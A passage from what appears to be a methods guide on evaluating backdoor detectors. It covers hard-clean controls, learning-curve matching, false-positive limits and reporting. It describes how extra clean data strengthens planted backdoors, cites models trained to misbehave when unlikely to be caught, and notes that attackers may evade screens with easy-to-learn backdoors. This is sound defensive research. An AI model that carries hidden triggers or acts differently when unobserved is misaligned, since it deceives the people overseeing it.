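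The team should also compare the number of steps to two or three higher losses, because two curves can cross at one loss and differ everywhere else. A reasonable tolerance is the variation between backdoored models that differ only in their random seed. If no setting matches the whole curve, the team can combine two kinds of change, such as four similar classes and a few rare subgroups, or report the mismatch. A close match also makes the stopping rule matter less, because both groups reach the target loss after about the same amount of training.

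The team should then discard the pilot models, train new ones with fresh seeds, and keep all the new models. Keeping only the runs that took about 6,000 steps would select for lucky or unlucky starts.

The need to match the curves is inferred from how the confound works, while holding other conditions equal is ordinary practice. Every group should have the same starting weights, architecture, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, data augmentation and number of training examples. If the backdoored model trains on 49,500 ordinary images and 500 poisoned ones, the control should train on 50,000 images. For language models, the answers should also have similar lengths and formats across groups, because a model trained on short answers has fewer tokens to learn from.

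### Why extra clean data is not neutral

Equalising the amount of data by adding clean examples to the backdoored model's training set can greatly strengthen the backdoor, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*.

One experiment used a small network that could already classify MNIST digits. It was fine-tuned on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network was then tested on patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits that had never had the patch in training. It classified only 9.8% of these images as 7. Adding 9,000 ordinary images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data raised the share to 60.5%.

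Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the share to 6.2%, so the amount of data doesn't explain the increase. Neither does the number of training steps, which was the same in every run. A better explanation is that every 0 to 4 in the first dataset had the patch and the label 7, so the network could predict the label from the digit's shape while making little use of the patch. Once the dataset included ordinary images of 0 to 4, shape alone was no longer enough to predict the label.

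The effect was even larger in a language model. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had instructions to answer in German. The prompts all contained the name "Michael", and none of the lists contained German. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. After they added 100,000 lists written for users with other names or no name by a copy without those instructions, the model answered 72% of prompts containing "Michael" in German. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still gave 0%.

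They explain the pattern with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is about 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. The formula doesn't cover everything, since in some of their experiments a large enough number of poisoned examples planted the backdoor without any clean data.

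The similarity of the clean data to the task also mattered in practice. Another experiment mixed clean data into examples of a model gaming the criteria for a task. Under the trigger prompt, 15.7% of answers were misaligned when the clean examples were similar tasks, 9.7% when they were general instructions and 6.0% when they were maths problems, compared with 6.7% without clean data.

A team should therefore settle the backdoored model's training data first and adjust only the clean control to match it. If the team has to change the backdoored data, for instance to plant the same backdoor in a model with a harder base task, it should remeasure the attack success rate and the learning curve. Otherwise a detector might seem to work better on harder tasks only because the backdoors there are stronger.

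### Changing only the labels

A benign twin controls for exposure to the trigger. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) shows how strictly a team can hold that exposure equal. Hwang and Seok wanted to know how many queries an auditor needs to find a working trigger in a backdoored classifier. They built two families of CIFAR-10 classifiers, FAST and SLOW, and defined a set of small candidate patterns for each test. In every classifier, exactly one pattern produced the attacker's label. The other patterns produced various wrong labels, and the families differed only in those wrong labels.

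Each FAST classifier had a SLOW partner that started from the same clean network and used the same stream of random numbers, so both trained on the same images with the same patterns in the same order. Hwang and Seok also lengthened training in proportion to the number of patterns, so that a classifier trained on each pattern about 16,000 times whether there were 12, 24 or 48 of them. All the classifiers kept a clean accuracy of at least 94.5%, compared with 95.1% for the starting network.

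The labels alone greatly changed how many queries an auditor needed. With 48 patterns, the best possible strategy finds the working trigger in at most five queries for a FAST classifier and at most 15 for a SLOW one. Yet the working triggers are equally effective, and each query, averaged over the family, returns each label equally often. Classifiers matched on a few summary statistics can therefore still differ in an important way, and the same could happen with a hard-clean control.

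Both families have backdoors, so neither is a clean control. A team could use the same procedure to train a backdoored model and its benign twin, changing only the labels of the triggered images. The team would still have to compare the two models' learning curves, because training on the same images doesn't guarantee that the tasks are equally difficult. In the version with 24 patterns, for example, one FAST classifier has to divide a group of eight patterns evenly between two labels, while its SLOW partner gives seven of the eight the same label. The SLOW classifier plausibly has less to learn.

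### Which models to train

A full comparison has four groups:

| Group | Base task | Trigger in the training data | Answers to triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-clean | Ordinary | No | None |
| Hard-clean | Harder | No | None |
| Benign twin | Ordinary | Yes | Normal |
| Backdoored | Ordinary | Yes | Chosen by the attacker |

Comparing backdoored with easy-clean models gives the usual result. The benign twins show how much of that result comes from the trigger's presence in the data, and the hard-clean models show how much could come from difficulty. The hard-clean group is the new part. Easy-clean models are standard, and TrojAI and Petrowitsch et al. both used clean models trained on the trigger.

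Near-misses, inputs that resemble triggered ones but have normal answers, make the comparison more demanding. For the backdoor that responds to classical music, Petrowitsch and colleagues included 252 prompts about other kinds of music alongside 500 triggered prompts. In their MNIST experiment, Clarke and colleagues put a patch in the opposite corner of half the untriggered digits, so the network couldn't treat every white patch as the trigger. If the backdoored models train on near-misses, the benign twins should too. The hard-clean models should also train on some, provided the team includes these near-misses when it measures difficulty.

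If the detector checks inputs at run time, the team should also show the trigger to clean models. *When the World Lies* (2026) does this for systems that control simulated robots. In one walking task, a clean system scored 940 with or without the trigger. In a task called Reacher, the trigger cut the clean system's success rate from 81% to 52%, although the system showed no tendency to take the attacker's chosen action. A detector could respond to this disturbance and seem to have found a backdoor.

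The final test should use tasks and triggers that played no part in designing the detector. If the team sets the threshold using hard-clean sign classifiers, it needs to estimate false alarms on other hard-clean models, preferably trained on a different dataset with a different source of difficulty. Published work such as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* tests on new triggers, and testing on new kinds of clean difficulty would extend that practice.

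### Counting models

When a detector judges whole models, the unit of analysis is the independently trained model, and counting anything else can exaggerate the evidence. Clymer and colleagues report results on 324 pairs of language models, each with one aligned model and one that misbehaves when it is unlikely to be caught. The pairs come from only 36 models, 18 of each type, so every model appears in 18 pairs, and a single unusual aligned model could cause 18 errors. The 36 models also fall into six classes, with six training runs in each, so the test covers fewer than 36 different kinds of model.

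*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measures false positives on 50 clean prompts per setting. Prompts are a sensible unit for a detector that judges inputs, but the result describes the model that received them. Testing 50 more prompts on the same model would not show how the detector behaves on a clean model with a harder task.

Small samples leave a lot of room for false alarms. If a detector's true false positive rate is $p$, the chance of no alarms in $n$ independent clean models is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate:

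$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Clean models, none flagged | Upper limit on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the six clean models raised no alarms after rescaling, so the false positive rate could still be as high as about 39%. *Patronus* (2025), which presents a defence for pre-trained language models, reports no false positives in 15 clean models, which gives a limit of about 18%. These limits are the highest rates the tests couldn't rule out, not estimates of the true rates.

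The limit applies to each group separately. A team with 53 easy-clean models and six hard-clean ones can't combine them to claim a rate below 5% on hard tasks. The calculation also assumes that the models are independent draws from the population of interest. Twenty seeds of one hard task give a limit only for that task. Four seeds of each of five hard tasks are more informative about hard tasks in general, though seeds of the same task aren't fully independent evidence.

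Pairing can reduce the number of models needed to compare average scores. With the invented scores used earlier, a team needs about 63 independent models per group to reliably detect the gap between hard-clean and backdoored models. If each hard-clean model shares its starting weights and random seed with a backdoored one, and scores within pairs have a correlation of 0.75, about 18 pairs are enough. Pairing may not help this much, because models trained on different tasks may have little in common even with the same seed. The team could estimate the correlation with a small pilot.

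### Objections to matching on difficulty

Matching on difficulty can remove a real effect of the backdoor, since a backdoor may raise the detector's score by making training harder. A team should therefore report comparisons with both easy-clean and hard-clean models.

No measure captures every kind of difficulty. Clymer and colleagues expected their misbehaving models to have the harder task, because those models must also work out whether they are likely to be caught. To test this, they measured how early in the network a probe could predict the model's answer, but this did no better than chance at picking out the misbehaving model. Adding random noise to the models' activations, however, identified it in 98% of pairs. The task may not have been harder, or the measure may have missed the difference. Either way, two models can match on a plausible measure of difficulty and still be very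 different inside.

A team can partly control for difficulty by matching the clean and backdoored models on one measure of it and reporting others. Training clean models at several levels of difficulty also helps. If their detector scores rise steadily with the number of steps and the backdoored models fall on the same line, difficulty is a good explanation for the backdoored models' scores. If the backdoored models lie well above the line for two different kinds of hard task, difficulty is a much less likely explanation, although some unmeasured kind of difficulty could still be responsible.

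A detector that responds to difficulty can still be useful for screening, where an alarm only leads to further checks. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have backdoors, and the detector flags 84% of those and 13% of the clean ones. It would flag about 137 models, of which about eight have backdoors. The share of backdoored models would be 6% among those flagged, up from 1% overall, and the auditor would have to examine only 137 models closely instead of 1,000.

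*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a backdoor detector for language-model inputs. A small draft model guesses the larger model's output, and the detector treats an unusually low rate of accepted guesses as a sign of a trigger. False positives come mainly from clean queries whose answers are hard for the draft model to predict, many of them short. The paper suggests running additional checks on suspicious queries, and warns that a threshold set on one kind of traffic may be wrong for another.

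Screening by difficulty has two problems that an overall false positive rate can hide. The false alarms fall mostly on people with unusual but legitimate training data, and an attacker may be able to avoid the screen with a backdoor that is easy to learn. A hard-clean control gives an estimate of the first problem, but it doesn't determine whether either problem is acceptable.

### What to report

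A study that uses a hard-clean control should report:

- the detector, its threshold and its definition of an alarm, including any intermediate verdicts, and whether the team fixed them before the test;
- the measure of difficulty, the tolerance for a match and the reason for choosing them;
- the learning curves of every group, with separate curves for triggered and ordinary examples;
- how the team made the clean task harder, and which settings it tried in the pilot;
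- the amount of data, starting weights, training recipe and output format of each group, with any differences that remain;
- the clean accuracy of every model and the attack success rate of every backdoored one;
- the number of independently trained models, tasks and seeds in each group, and any runs that the team excluded;
- the score of every model, and the AUROC against each clean group separately;
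- the false positive rate in each clean group, with its upper limit;
- the results on tasks and triggers that the team did not use to develop the detector.
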